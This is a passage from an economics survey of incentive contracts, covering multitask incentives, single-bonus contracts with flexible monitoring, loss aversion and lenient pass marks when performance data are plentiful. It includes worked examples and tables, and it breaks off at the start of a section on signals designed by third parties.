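The best-known advice on multiple tasks, from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), is more cautious about incentives. They discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

In their model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, and pay is a base wage plus a fixed rate for each unit of measured performance. Suppose only the first task has a usable measure, with noise of variance σ². If the agent does some of both tasks, the best rate is

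α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ measure how much the principal gains from slightly more effort on tasks 1 and 2, and r measures the agent's aversion to risk. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much the burden of extra effort on one task rises as the agent puts more effort into the other.

Let B₁, B₂, C₁₁, C₂₂ and rσ² all equal 1. If the tasks don't affect each other (C₁₂ = 0), the rate is 0.5. If they compete for the teacher's energy (C₁₂ = 0.5), it falls to 0.29, because a reward for test results also draws effort away from the other task. If one task makes the other easier (C₁₂ = −0.5), it rises to 0.86.

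The best rate can be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who wants a builder to finish on time and to be careful and courteous, which she can't measure. The job is worthless without some care, and the builder can move attention freely from one task to the other. Any reward for finishing on time would lead him to stop taking care, so the homeowner should pay a fixed price, even if he is risk neutral. A fixed price works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do a certain amount of work without a financial incentive, whereas Li and Yang assume that they do none.

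Better scanner data have different effects in the two models. Suppose both of the cashier's tasks are measured and compete for her energy (C₁₂ = 0.5), and the other figures stay at 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula then gives a rate of 0.4 for each task. If the scanner becomes perfectly accurate, the rate rises to 0.75 for scanning and 0.5 for warmth, because the principal now wants more effort from the cashier. In Li and Yang's model the intended effort is fixed, so better scanner data only change which kind of neglect is hardest to deter.

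A firm can also avoid the conflict by dividing the tasks between workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, with two workers, it should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest. Strong incentives for the first worker then don't draw effort away from the tasks that are harder to measure. For example, a shop could pay one employee based on scanning speed and pay another a fixed wage to help customers.

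### Evidence from management surveys

Li and Yang look for support in surveys of how firms manage their staff. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*, Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) studied 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Trained interviewers telephoned plant managers in 2004, asked open questions about 18 practices, and scored each answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The managers didn't know they were being scored, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' finances. The response rate was 54%. At 64 of the firms, a second interviewer spoke to a second manager, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.73.

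Firms with higher scores were more productive and profitable, and more likely to survive. When asked about promotion, one British firm described the four-colour rating scheme that Li and Yang cite, which illustrates a score of 5. Another British firm promoted people based on experience, which illustrates a score of 1.

According to Li and Yang, the surveys also show that similar firms differ in whether they reward individuals or whole shifts and plants, and that group evaluation is most common where firms lack the information technology to identify individual contributions. Their theory predicts both this pattern and the finer grading at firms with better technology.

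But the patterns have other possible explanations. Bloom and Van Reenen attribute about half of the worst-managed firms to weak competition and to family firms that pass control to the eldest son. Strong competition may lead a firm both to buy better computers and to rate its staff more carefully, without the computers causing the more careful ratings. The survey scores also measure something broader than the theory describes. A score of 5 for promotion means that a firm actively identifies and develops its best people, which it could do with two grades or with ten. The 18 scores don't measure what a rating system costs to run or how much a firm would save in wages by refining it.

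Li and Yang say that the role of information technology in these findings still needs to be established. They suggest a field experiment in which a retailer randomly varies the quality of scanner data among otherwise similar stores. If their theory is right, the stores with better scanner data should put more of their resources into analysing customer feedback.

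## When is a single bonus the best contract?

Unlike the principal in Li and Yang's model, a firm may not yet have performance data, in which case it must decide how much to collect before it pays the agent. Georgiadis and Szentes find that, for many kinds of agent, the best contract is then a base wage plus one fixed bonus, no matter how cheap the data is.

Such contracts are common. Georgiadis and Szentes cite surveys of pay in consulting and banking, as well as the economist Canice Prendergast's observation that the threat of dismissal may be the most common two-wage contract, since pay varies little with performance but poor performers lose their jobs.

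### Watching until the evidence is clear

In the model, the agent chooses his effort a once. The principal then watches a running total, X, which rises at an average rate of a, with random fluctuations. After time t, the total is normally distributed with mean a·t and variance t. Each unit of time costs her 1, and she can decide when to stop based on what she has seen so far.

For example, a supervisor might listen to a sample of an agent's calls, add up her ratings as she goes, and stop when she has heard enough. Time in the model measures how much evidence she has gathered. The agent's effort doesn't change while she listens, and neither of them is impatient.

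The principal commits to a stopping rule and to a wage for every path the total might take. No wage can be below a floor. She wants the agent to exert a target effort, a*, at the lowest average cost of wages and monitoring combined.

### Why pay depends only on the score

When effort is continuous, a record's score replaces its z-value. The score is the rate at which the logarithm of the record's probability rises with effort, measured at the target effort. If the agent's alternative is to reduce effort by a small amount δ, the record's z-value is approximately δ times its score.

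After watching for time t, the score is

s = X − a*t,

the amount by which the total exceeds its average under the target effort. If the target is 1, a total of 3 after one unit of time and a total of 6 after four units both have a score of 2, so they earn the same wage. Noting the total halfway through would not help the principal, because the scores of the two halves add up to the score of the whole. Georgiadis and Szentes prove that the same is true of the entire path, for any stopping rule.

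This result relies on the first-order approach, which considers only small departures from the target effort. For larger departures, the time taken matters. A total of 3 after one unit of time is about 8% as likely from an agent who makes no effort as from one who meets the target, while a total of 6 after four units is about 2% as likely. The total of 6 is therefore better evidence that the agent didn't idle, although both totals are equally good evidence that he didn't fall slightly short of the target effort.

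### Scores average to zero and cost their variance

If the agent exerts the target effort, the score moves only by luck and has no tendency to rise or fall. Its average when the principal stops is therefore zero under any stopping rule with a finite average duration. Conversely, for any distribution of scores with an average of zero and a finite variance, there is a stopping rule that produces it. This is a known result on the Skorokhod embedding problem in probability theory.

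For example, the principal could watch the score until it reaches −1 or 1, and stop if it is −1. If it is 1, she could continue until it reaches 0 or 3. The final score is then −1 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/3 and 3 with probability 1/6, so its mean is zero.

Each unit of watching time adds 1 to the variance of the score, so the average watching time equals the variance of the final score. In this example both are 2. The principal can therefore choose a distribution of scores instead of a stopping rule, at a cost equal to the distribution's variance, which makes this an information design problem.

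### A worked example

Suppose the principal stops watching when the score reaches −1 or 2, and pays a bonus only at 2. Let p be the probability of finishing at 2. The expected final score is zero, so 2p − (1 − p) = 0 and p = 1/3. The average watching time equals the variance of the final score, which is (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 4 = 2.

The incentive constraint now concerns small changes in effort:

Σ P(s)u(w(s))s ≥ c′,

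where P(s) is the probability of each score and c′ is the marginal cost of effort at the target. If the bonus adds b to the agent's utility, the left side is (1/3) × 2 × b = 2b/3, because the base wage cancels out. The bonus must therefore add 1.5c′. With stopping scores of −l and h, it must add c′(1/l + 1/h), and watching takes lh units of time on average. Stopping sooner saves time but requires a larger bonus.

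The best stopping scores depend on the agent's utility. Suppose u(w) = log w, with a wage floor of 1. Effort a costs the agent c(a) = a⁴/4, and the target effort is 1, so c′(1) = 1. The table compares stopping at −1 and 2 with the best choice of scores, and shows how that choice changes if each unit of time costs 4.

| Price of time | Stopping scores | Chance of bonus | Wage with bonus | Average wage | Watching cost | Total cost |
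|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 and 2 | 33% | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.00 | 4.16 |
| 1 | −0.54 and 2.87 (best) | 16% | 8.9 | 2.26 | 1.56 | 3.82 |
| 4 | −0.50 and 1.80 (best) | 22% | 12.9 | 3.59 | 3.59 | 7.18 |

When the price of time is 1, the principal's best rule is to stop watching quickly if the news is bad but to wait for strong good news. At a higher price, she watches for less time and pays a larger bonus more often, but spends more on watching overall. Georgiadis and Szentes find the same pattern in their simulations. They also show that a higher target effort requires both more watching and a larger bonus.

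### Why two scores are enough

An extra score can waste money. In the example with scores −1, 0 and 3, the cheapest contract pays a bonus only at 3, so the principal gains nothing by distinguishing −1 from 0. She could replace those two scores with their weighted average, −0.6, by watching until the score reaches −0.6 or 3. The chance of a bonus is still 1/6 and the bonus still has to add 2 to the agent's utility, but the average watching time falls from 2 to 1.8.

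It is harder to show that she shouldn't pay different bonuses for different high scores. Georgiadis and Szentes start by fixing the price of incentives, λ. Each score then has a net cost to the principal, which is the wage, minus the value of the incentive it provides, plus the cost of watching:

Z(s) = w − λ[s·u(w) − c′] + s².

Here w is the cheapest wage for that score, given λ. The principal wants the mean-zero distribution of scores with the lowest average Z.

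At low scores, the wage is at its floor and the watching cost makes the graph of Z curve upwards. Once the score is high enough for the wage to leave the floor, the graph curves downwards, because it becomes worthwhile to spread the scores out and pay more for the best ones. At still higher scores, the watching cost dominates and the graph curves upwards again. A straight line drawn beneath the graph can touch it at two points, one on each side of the section that curves downwards. If zero lies between the scores at these points, the principal should use those two scores. This is concavification turned upside down, because she is minimising a cost.

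### A game against the price of incentives

λ depends on the distribution of scores, but the principal uses λ to choose that distribution. Georgiadis and Szentes resolve this remaining circularity by imagining a zero-sum game. The principal chooses the distribution to minimise the average of Z, and an opponent called Nature chooses λ to maximise it.

Nature would raise λ if the agent had too little incentive, since each unit of missing incentive adds λ to the principal's cost, and would lower λ if he had more than enough. Nature therefore leaves λ unchanged only when the incentive constraint holds exactly. In the worked example, the principal's best reply depends on λ as follows.

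| λ | Principal's best scores | Incentive provided (1 is needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.90 | −0.35 and 2.55 | 0.61 |
| 3.12 | −0.54 and 2.87 | 1.00 |
| 3.38 | −0.79 and 3.26 | 1.53 |

When λ is below about 2.49, the principal's best reply is not to watch at all. The players' choices are best replies to each other only when λ is about 3.12, which gives the contract in the second row of the earlier table. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, this equilibrium also solves the principal's original problem, in which λ adjusts after she has chosen the distribution.

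### Which agents should have a single bonus?

The argument needs the graph's downward bend to fade at high scores. Where the wage is above its floor, the curvature of the graph is

2 + λ²u′(w)³/u″(w).

The 2 comes from the cost of watching. The other term is negative because u″ is negative for a risk-averse agent. Georgiadis and Szentes prove that if u′³/u″ rises steadily towards zero as the wage increases, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the principal uses two scores and pays two wages.

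An agent with constant absolute risk aversion always meets this condition. His dislike of a gamble over a fixed sum of money doesn't change as his wage rises. With constant relative risk aversion, it is his dislike of a gamble over a fixed percentage of his wage that doesn't change, and he meets the condition if his coefficient of relative risk aversion is above 1/2. Logarithmic utility qualifies because its coefficient is 1. In the simulations, the best contract for an agent with a coefficient just above 1/2 pays a large bonus rarely, while the best contract for one with a coefficient close to 1 pays a smaller bonus more often.

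If the utility function doesn't meet the condition, the string may touch the graph at more than two points. Georgiadis and Szentes prove that, whenever the game has an equilibrium, some best contract still has only two or three wages. All the scores that might be best lie on one straight line, and only one of them is negative. If pairing the negative score with one positive score gives too little incentive, and pairing it with another gives too much, a mixture of the two pairs gives exactly enough, using only three scores.

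A single bonus is also still the best contract under several changes to the model. Many other convex functions of the score can replace s² in the average that defines the cost of a distribution. The agent can have an outside option, in which case the base wage may be above the floor. He can also have only two effort levels.

The contract is more complicated when the principal also has a free signal of effort, such as the company's profits. She should then watch the agent only if the free signal's score is within a certain range. The score is updated from there as she watches, and she stops when it reaches either end of the range. If the free signal's score is below the range, she pays the floor wage without watching. If it is above the range, she pays a wage that rises with the free signal. Georgiadis and Szentes note that this resembles a typical bonus plan for executives.

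### Large departures from the target effort

A contract that deters the agent from slightly reducing effort may not deter the agent from making no effort at all. With stopping scores of −l and h, the bonus adds c′/h to the agent's average utility. In the worked example, this is about 0.35, which exceeds the effort cost of 0.25, and the agent prefers the target to every other effort level. If the cost of effort were a²/2 instead, the marginal cost at the target would still be 1, so the first-order approach would give the same contract. But the target effort would then cost 0.5, more than the 0.35 the bonus adds, so the agent would prefer to make no effort.

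Georgiadis and Szentes prove that their contract works if the marginal cost of effort rises steeply enough. In simulations with a relative risk aversion of 0.7, a wage floor of 0.1 and a marginal cost of a^k, where a is effort, the contract can induce any effort up to 1 if k is at least 5.

The distinction between small and large departures is especially important for agents with a relative risk aversion below 1/2. For them, Georgiadis and Szentes find that the principal can bring her cost as close as she likes to the first-best cost. Their model has no outside option, so the first-best cost is simply the wage floor. In the authors' slides, Georgiadis and Szentes construct a series of contracts that approaches it. With u(w) = w^(3/4), which has a relative risk aversion of 1/4, a floor of zero and a marginal cost of 1, one such series is:

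| Stopping scores | Chance of bonus | Bonus | Average wage | Watching cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.125 and 4 | 3% | 16.7 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| −0.001 and 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| −0.000001 and 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 100 million | 0.01 | 0.01 |

These contracts are the reverse of Mirrlees's severe penalty. The agent almost always receives the floor wage but has a tiny chance of an enormous reward. The principal usually stops monitoring almost at once, so she spends little on it.

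However, the theorem uses only the constraint on small changes in effort, and it fails when the agent can idle. An idle agent always receives at least the floor wage. To make him work, a contract must raise his average utility above the utility of the floor wage by at least the full cost of his effort. If that cost is 0.25, as in the worked example, the average wage in this series can't be below about 0.16. The last two contracts in the table pay less than that on average, so the agent would idle and take the floor wage.

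Neither theorem covers the square-root utility used in earlier examples, which has a relative risk aversion of exactly 1/2. If the wage floor is zero and the contract only has to deter small departures, the principal can bring her cost arbitrarily close to 2c′ but can't reach it, so there is no best contract.

### Why a fixed observation period gives many wages

The single bonus depends on the principal's freedom to stop the review when she likes. If she must instead fix its length in advance, the final score is normally distributed, so it can take any value, and the wage rule gives a different wage for every score above a certain level.

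In the worked example with logarithmic utility, the best fixed review lasts about 1.98 units of time. The agent receives the floor wage of 1 if his score is below about 0.25, and about 3.9 times his score otherwise. Wages and watching together cost about 4.73 on average, 24% more than under the flexible rule. A fixed review continues even when the score is so low that a bonus is unlikely, and it sometimes ends when a little more watching could have settled whether the agent gets one.

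Richer data need not lead to more detailed pay. One reason is that a principal with a flexible review stops it only when the score reaches one of two values, so her data never contain the intermediate scores that would warrant intermediate wages.

### The temptation to skip the review

Once the agent has worked, the principal would rather cancel the review. In the worked example, cancelling it and paying only the base wage would save her an expected 1.56 on watching and 1.26 on the bonus. If she is free to do this, no equilibrium exists in which the agent is certain to make the target effort.

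The temptation continues during the review. If the score has reached 2.8, the agent has a 98% chance of earning the bonus, and the principal would like to abandon the review before he does. She therefore has to commit to the stopping rule as well as the wages, and the agent must be able to check that she has followed it.

Georgiadis and Szentes assume that the principal can commit to both the review policy and the pay scheme. They have in mind a firm that evaluates its workers periodically, with each evaluation short compared with the employment cycle. This makes the assumption more plausible, because a firm that regularly cancelled reviews would lose its employees' trust. The principal could also give an outsider fixed instructions for the review. But a review of fixed length is easier to verify than one that ends when a score reaches a certain value, so a firm whose employees don't trust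 it may prefer the fixed review despite its higher cost.

### Risk-neutral agents

Other economists have shown that a single bonus can be the best contract when the principal uses existing data. The simplest reason for a single bonus is that the agent is risk neutral, so the principal should pay only for the strongest evidence of effort. With detailed data, this could mean a very large payment for a very rare performance record, so these theories also restrict wages.

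Oyer (2000), in *A Theory of Sales Quotas with Limited Liability and Rent Sharing*, shows that a bonus for meeting a sales quota can be the best contract. In his model, pay can't fall as sales rise. Suppose sales can be low, medium, good or exceptional, and exceptional sales depend more on luck than good ones do.

| Sales | Probability with effort | Probability without effort | z-value |
|---|---|---|---|
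| Low | 0.4 | 0.68 | −0.7 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| Exceptional | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.3 |

If effort costs c, a bonus for good sales alone would cost 1.67c on average, but the principal would then pay less for exceptional sales than for good ones. If pay can't fall as sales rise, she should choose the quota with the highest average z-value across the results that meet it. That quota is medium sales, with an average of 0.467 and a cost of 2.14c. A quota of good sales would cost 2.22c. Georgiadis and Szentes describe the bonus in this model as starting at the result with the highest score, but the cheapest quota can be lower, as it is here.

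Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, considers promises that no court will enforce. The principal pays the bonus only because breaking her promise would damage a valuable relationship, so the value of the relationship limits how much she can credibly promise. To give a risk-neutral agent the strongest incentive within this limit, the principal should promise the full amount after every record with a positive z-value and nothing extra after the others. In the sales example, this means a bonus for medium sales or better. It provides an incentive of 0.28 times the bonus, so the relationship must be valuable enough to support a bonus of at least 3.57c. Levin finds that two levels of pay are best even if performance is measured subjectively.

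Theorists differ over how much these results depend on risk neutrality. Oyer reports similar results when he relaxes the assumption. But *The Optimality of Simple Contracts* (Herweg, Müller and Weinschenk, 2008) points out that other well-known derivations of a single bonus, which assume both risk neutrality and limited liability, no longer hold if the agent is even somewhat risk averse.

### Agents who dislike disappointment

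Herweg and colleagues explain the single bonus by loss aversion. Their agent compares his wage with every other wage he might have received, and a loss hurts him more than an equal gain pleases him. Suppose he may earn 5,000, 4,400 or 4,000. If he receives 4,400, he feels a loss of 600 relative to the highest wage and a gain of 400 relative to the lowest. If κ is the weight he puts on losses relative to gains and the three wages are equally likely, his expected net loss is

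(κ − 1) × (600 + 400 + 1,000)/9,

or about 111 when κ is 1.5. The principal has to compensate him for this.

Every step up in pay from one grade to the next strengthens the agent's incentive and also adds to his expected disappointment. If he is otherwise risk neutral, both effects are proportional to the size of the step. The principal should therefore put the entire difference in pay at the step that provides incentives most cheaply.

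In one example, the agent's performance is rated excellent with probability 0.3, satisfactory with probability 0.35 and inadequate with probability 0.35. One more unit of effort would raise the probability of an excellent rating by 0.4 and of a satisfactory rating by 0.1, and the marginal cost of effort is 0.5. If κ is 1.5 and the agent has no other dislike of risk, paying a bonus only for excellent work costs 0.164 more than the first-best cost. Paying a single bonus for either satisfactory or excellent work costs 0.099 more than first-best, while a three-wage contract that gets half the incentive from each step up in rating costs 0.131 more.

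The more generous bonus is cheaper partly because the agent expects to receive it 65% of the time. Working harder makes the bonus more certain, which reduces the risk of disappointment, so loss aversion encourages him to work. If he expected the bonus less than half the time, a little more effort would make his pay less predictable, and loss aversion would discourage him from working harder.

A single bonus can also be best for an agent who is both loss averse and risk averse. Herweg and colleagues give the agent in this example square-root utility and find that the best contract has three wages if κ is 1.1 but only two if κ is 1.3. They published a later version of the paper in 2010 as *Binary Payment Schemes*.

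Their main theorem assumes that κ is at most 2. An agent with a higher κ might refuse a free lottery ticket because his fear of not winning would outweigh his hope of winning. He may also be hard to manage, since he can make his pay more predictable by working as hard as possible or not at all. Herweg and colleagues show that the principal can sometimes solve this problem by ignoring bad results at random, which may also lower her costs. A noisier signal can therefore be better than the original, contrary to Blackwell's order. *Loss Aversion, Moral Hazard, and Stochastic Contracts* finds a similar pattern when the principal can randomise pay and the agent has limited liability. The best contract then always pays the high wage after a good signal and sometimes pays it after a bad one.

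These theories make different predictions about a firm that receives detailed data for free. In Georgiadis and Szentes's model, a risk-averse agent's pay varies with the data when the data are very good, because the firm doesn't need a further review. If the agent is loss averse enough, he should get a single bonus even though the firm could distinguish many levels of performance.

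## How much does a pass-or-fail contract lose when data are plentiful?

If the agent is risk averse, the best contract usually varies pay with the details of the data, so a principal who uses a single pass mark pays more in wages than she needs to. In Li and Yang's example with square-root utility, she pays 12.5% more than she would with the full data. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) show in *Monitoring with Rich Data* that this loss almost disappears when she has many independent signals of the same effort.

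In their model, the agent chooses his effort once and the principal then sees n signals of it. For example, a quality control system might scan a widget n times for faults, or n students might each review a course. Wages have a floor, but an idle agent paid the floor wage would be worse off than if he had refused the contract. The principal can therefore leave the agent no better off than his outside option. With unlimited data she would know his effort and pay only the first-best cost, so the question is how quickly her cost approaches that figure as n grows.

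### The rate at which the excess cost shrinks

The answer depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. If p₁(x) and p₀(x) are the probabilities of signal x when the agent works and when he idles, the divergence that matters here is

KL = Σ p₀(x) ln[p₀(x)/p₁(x)].

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, averaged over the signals an idle agent would produce. It is zero if effort doesn't affect the signal, and large if idling often produces results that are rare among agents who work. For the agent who wins a client with probability 0.8 if he works and 0.4 if he doesn't, it is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. Swapping work and idleness in the formula gives 0.33 instead.

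Frick and colleagues prove that, under the best contract of any kind, the principal's cost exceeds the first-best cost by

exp[−KL · n + o(n)],

where o(n) stands for a remainder that becomes negligible relative to n. If the agent has several less costly alternatives to the intended effort, KL is the smallest of their divergences, which belongs to the alternative that is hardest to detect. The same expression holds for the best contract with only two wages. In the client example, each additional client eventually reduces the excess cost by about a third, whether pay is detailed or not.

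The two contracts may cost different amounts, because the remainders may differ. But the theorem implies that, given enough signals, a small amount of extra data saves the principal more than detailed pay does. For example, a principal with a pass mark and 1% more data pays less than one with the best possible contract.

### Why the pass mark should be lenient

When the agent is held to his outside option, the excess cost is compensation for risk. For large n it shrinks at the same exponential rate as the variance of the agent's utility from pay. Let P₁ and P₀ be the chances of passing for an agent who works and one who idles. The difference in utility between the two wages has to be c/(P₁ − P₀), so the variance is

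c² P₁(1 − P₁)/(P₁ − P₀)².

A test can mistakenly fail an agent who worked (a false fail) or pass one who was idle (a false pass). Suppose each mistake has a probability of 2%. Cutting false fails to 0.2% reduces the variance by 90%, while cutting false passes to 0.2% reduces it by less than 4%. The effects differ because false fails expose a working agent to risk, whereas false passes only require a slightly wider gap between the two wages.

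The principal should therefore lower the pass mark, accepting more false passes in return for fewer false fails. Frick and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose effort is 0 or 1. Each signal is normally distributed with mean equal to his effort and variance 1. His utility from a wage w is 1 − e^(−ηw), where η measures his aversion to risk, and an effort of 1 lowers his utility by c. With η = 0.1 and c = 0.8, the first-best cost is −ln(1 − c)/η, or about 16.1. The table, calculated from their model, compares three pass marks for the average of 10 signals.

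| Pass mark | False fails | False passes | Wage after a pass | Wage after a fail | Excess over first-best cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 5.7% | 19.1 | −0.5 | 1.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.22% | 38% | 16.2 | −3.9 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.08% | 50% | 16.2 | −5.9 | 0.05 |

A pass mark halfway between the two average results is by far the most expensive. With a pass mark of zero, an idle agent passes half the time, but the deduction for failing is large enough that he gains nothing by idling.

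The pass mark can be lenient, but it can't stay below the average result of an idle agent as data accumulate. If it did, an idle agent would almost always pass, and only an enormous penalty could deter him. Mirrlees's scheme uses such penalties, but the wage floor rules them out. The penalties in the table are moderate, and idle agents incur them often.

The pass mark applies to the likelihood ratio of the whole record, which in this example depends only on the average signal. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* derives the same kind of test from the Neyman-Pearson lemma. For any given chance of passing an idle agent, no other test passes a working agent more often. If several alternatives to the intended effort are tempting, the agent has to pass a separate test against each.

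More detailed pay can't improve the rate. For the variance to fall this quickly, pay must be almost flat across all the results that a working agent is at all likely to produce. But if the flat range extended below an idle agent's average result, he would receive the same pay as one who worked. A lenient pass mark makes the flat range as wide as this limit allows. Frick and colleagues also show that the best contract turns into a lenient pass mark as n grows. In the example with 10 signals and a wage floor of about −6.9, the best two-wage contract and the best contract of any kind both cost about 0.03 more than first-best, and they differ by less than 0.01.

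### Why linear pay improves slowly

Many workers receive linear pay, such as a fixed commission on every sale. In the example, the cheapest linear contract pays 16.1 times the average signal, plus a fixed sum of about 13/n. The principal can't reduce this rate with more data, because working always raises the average signal by 1 and the extra pay has to cover the cost of effort. The average signal has a variance of 1/n, so the agent's pay has a variance of about 259/n. The fixed sum compensates him for this risk and accounts for all of the excess cost.

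With a lenient pass mark, bad luck affects the agent only if it is severe enough to take him below the mark, which soon becomes extremely unlikely. Linear pay exposes him to every small fluctuation. Its excess cost is of order 1/n in general, so a two-wage contract is always cheaper in this model once the data are rich enough. (The comparison leaves out the separate argument that linear pay is harder to exploit.)

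The next table shows the excess over the first-best cost of 16.1. The upper limits and the figures for linear pay are calculated from formulas in the paper, and the remaining column is calculated from the same model.

| Signals | Two wages, upper limit | Two wages, pass mark of 0 | Linear pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.7 | 0.80 | 2.59 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.65 |

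The limit for two wages is very loose when there are few signals, and it doesn't apply below five. By 20 signals it is tight enough to decide the comparison with linear pay, which would need about 3,200 signals to get within 0.004 of the first-best cost. The formula for linear pay also ignores the wage floor, but cutting off the lowest wages would change only the figures, not the 1/n rate.

### How much data is enough?

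A rate of convergence describes what happens as n grows large. Two contracts with the same rate can have quite different costs at n = 10. When the rates differ, the contract with the faster rate might become cheaper only once both costs are so close to the first-best that the difference hardly matters. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2024), in *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships*, use rates to study repeated relationships and say that their practical value has to be judged case by case, because a rate leaves out terms that depend on the details.

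Frick and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem establishes nothing about any particular n. They respond with the normal example, in which a lenient pass mark does well with a moderate amount of data, while its advantage over linear pay is still large enough to matter. With only two signals, linear pay is cheaper than a pass mark of zero (an excess of 6.5 against 10.9), but with three the pass mark is cheaper.

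The reply is convincing for signals as strong as these, each of which shifts by a full standard deviation when the agent works. If effort shifted each signal by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the principal would need 100 times as many signals for the same results. The table's rows would then describe 500, 1,000 and 2,000 signals, and 30 student reviews would contain less evidence than a single signal in the example. Data are therefore "rich" only if they provide strong evidence in total, and a long record of weak or repetitive signals may not. The theorem also extends to some kinds of correlated signals, with a different formula for the rate.

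### When the wage floor is high

The case for leniency depends on whether the principal can hold the agent to his outside option. Frick and colleagues also consider severe limited liability, where an agent who idles and collects the floor wage does at least as well as one who refuses the contract. A salaried employee whose employer can withhold a bonus but not cut the salary may be in this position.

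The principal can no longer offset false passes with a deduction after a fail, so each one makes idling more attractive and increases the rent she must leave to an agent who works. Take the agent from the earlier examples with square-root utility, an effort cost of 4, an outside option of zero and a wage floor of zero, and suppose his effort again determines the mean of normal signals. The first-best cost is 16.

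| Signals | Average wage bill with pass mark of 0 | Average wage bill with pass mark of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.2 | 19.2 |
| 20 | 64.0 | 16.6 |

If the pass mark is zero, an idle agent passes half the time no matter how many signals there are, and the wage bill never falls below 64. The principal should instead set the mark where the record is about equally likely under work and idleness, so that failing an agent who worked and passing one who idled become rare at the same rate.

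Two-wage contracts still approach the first-best cost as fast as any other contract, but this rate is lower. The rate equals the Chernoff distance, which is the divergence from each of the two signal distributions to a third distribution midway between them. In the normal example, the rate is 1/8 instead of 1/2, so the principal needs roughly four times as much data. If the agent has more than two effort levels, only the test against the least costly level needs the stricter pass mark.

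### Small reductions in effort

A more serious limitation is the assumption that the agent chooses from a finite list of effort levels. However close together those levels are, the principal can tell them apart almost perfectly with enough data. Frick and colleagues note that the excess cost would no longer shrink exponentially if effort could vary continuously, and they leave that case open.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) address this question in *How Humans Help LLMs*, which studies how to pay people who label training data for language models. They find that the ranking reverses, with an excess cost of order 1/√(n log n) for two wages and 1/n for linear pay. No contract can improve on the order 1/n. Their proof for two wages covers pass-or-fail signals, and a follow-up, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), extends it to normal and other distributions.

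If the pass mark is very lenient, the agent can ease off considerably with little risk of failing, so the mark has to be close to the typical result at the intended effort. The bonus must also be large enough to stop him from idling altogether. With a bonus that large, a mark exactly at the typical result would lead him to work harder than intended, to be safe. The principal therefore has to set the mark slightly lower, by an amount of order √(log n/n). There, a small change in effort affects his chance of passing just enough to make the intended effort his best choice, but a noticeable share of agents who exert that effort still fail.

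Suppose the agent in the normal example can choose any effort a at a cost of 0.8a², and the principal wants an effort of 1. With 1,000 signals, the cheapest two-wage contract costs about 0.70 more than first-best, and linear pay costs about 0.32 more. With 10,000 signals, these gaps fall to 0.18 and 0.03. Even then, about 0.7% of agents who make the intended effort miss the bonus under the two-wage contract.

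Which result applies depends on the job. An inspector either opens a machine or signs the form without looking. That choice can be detected with plentiful data, so a lenient pass mark works well for this job. Someone who can work a little more slowly every hour is closer to the continuous case. Liu and colleagues show that if the effort levels are a distance r apart, the exponential rate is proportional to r². Halving the distance therefore quadruples the data that a lenient pass mark needs.

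Frequent changes of effort cause a similar difficulty. If the agent can adjust his effort T times while the n signals accumulate, Frick and colleagues find that the exponential rate is divided by T, since each choice affects only a fraction of the data. An agent who chooses his effort every quarter has to pass four tests, and the principal needs about four times as much data as for a single choice. If he can adjust as often as signals arrive, the theorem no longer applies.

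### Choosing between monitoring systems

Where the main theorem applies, it implies that the monitoring system with the higher divergence is better once data are plentiful, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. How burdensome the agent finds each effort choice matters only because it determines which alternatives are less burdensome than the intended effort. This ranking of systems agrees with Kim's test, which is based on the spread of the evidence, and covers almost all the pairs that Kim's test cannot rank.

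Frick and colleagues compare two systems that each produce a good or a bad signal:

| System | Bad signal if the agent works | Bad signal if he idles | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable bad news | 1% | 80% | 3.2 |
| Reliable good news | 20% | 99% | 1.5 |

When the principal sees only one signal, neither system is better in every problem. With many signals, reliable bad news is worth about twice as much per signal, because it rarely counts against an agent who worked. This advantage disappears under severe limited liability, where the two systems have the same rate because the Chernoff distance gives equal weight to the two kinds of mistake.

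### Do firms set lenient pass marks?

Frick and colleagues cite a 1998 survey by Joseph and Kalwani on bonuses for sales staff as evidence for leniency. When asked how selective they were in awarding bonuses, firms most often chose the least selective answer, that 75–100% of workers received one. Joseph and Kalwani concluded that firms tend to reward acceptable rather than exceptional performance.

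This fits the theory better than it fits models in which a bonus is rare, such as Georgiadis and Szentes's example, where an agent who makes the target effort receives one only 16% of the time. But a high pass rate doesn't prove that the mark is lenient. In the normal example with 20 signals, almost 99% of working agents pass even when the mark is halfway between the two average results. To tell whether a mark is lenient, we would need to know how often an idle agent would pass, which can't be inferred from the survey answer. A firm might also pay 80% of its staff a bonus because its data are noisy or its managers dislike refusing people.

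## What happens when someone other than the principal designs the signal?

A firm may also pay most of its staff a bonus because it didn't choose the test. Footballers negotiate over which results will earn them a bonus, and a board of directors influences what shareholders learn about managers. The principal still writes the contract, but she has to base it on a signal someone else designed.

### Dividing the surplus

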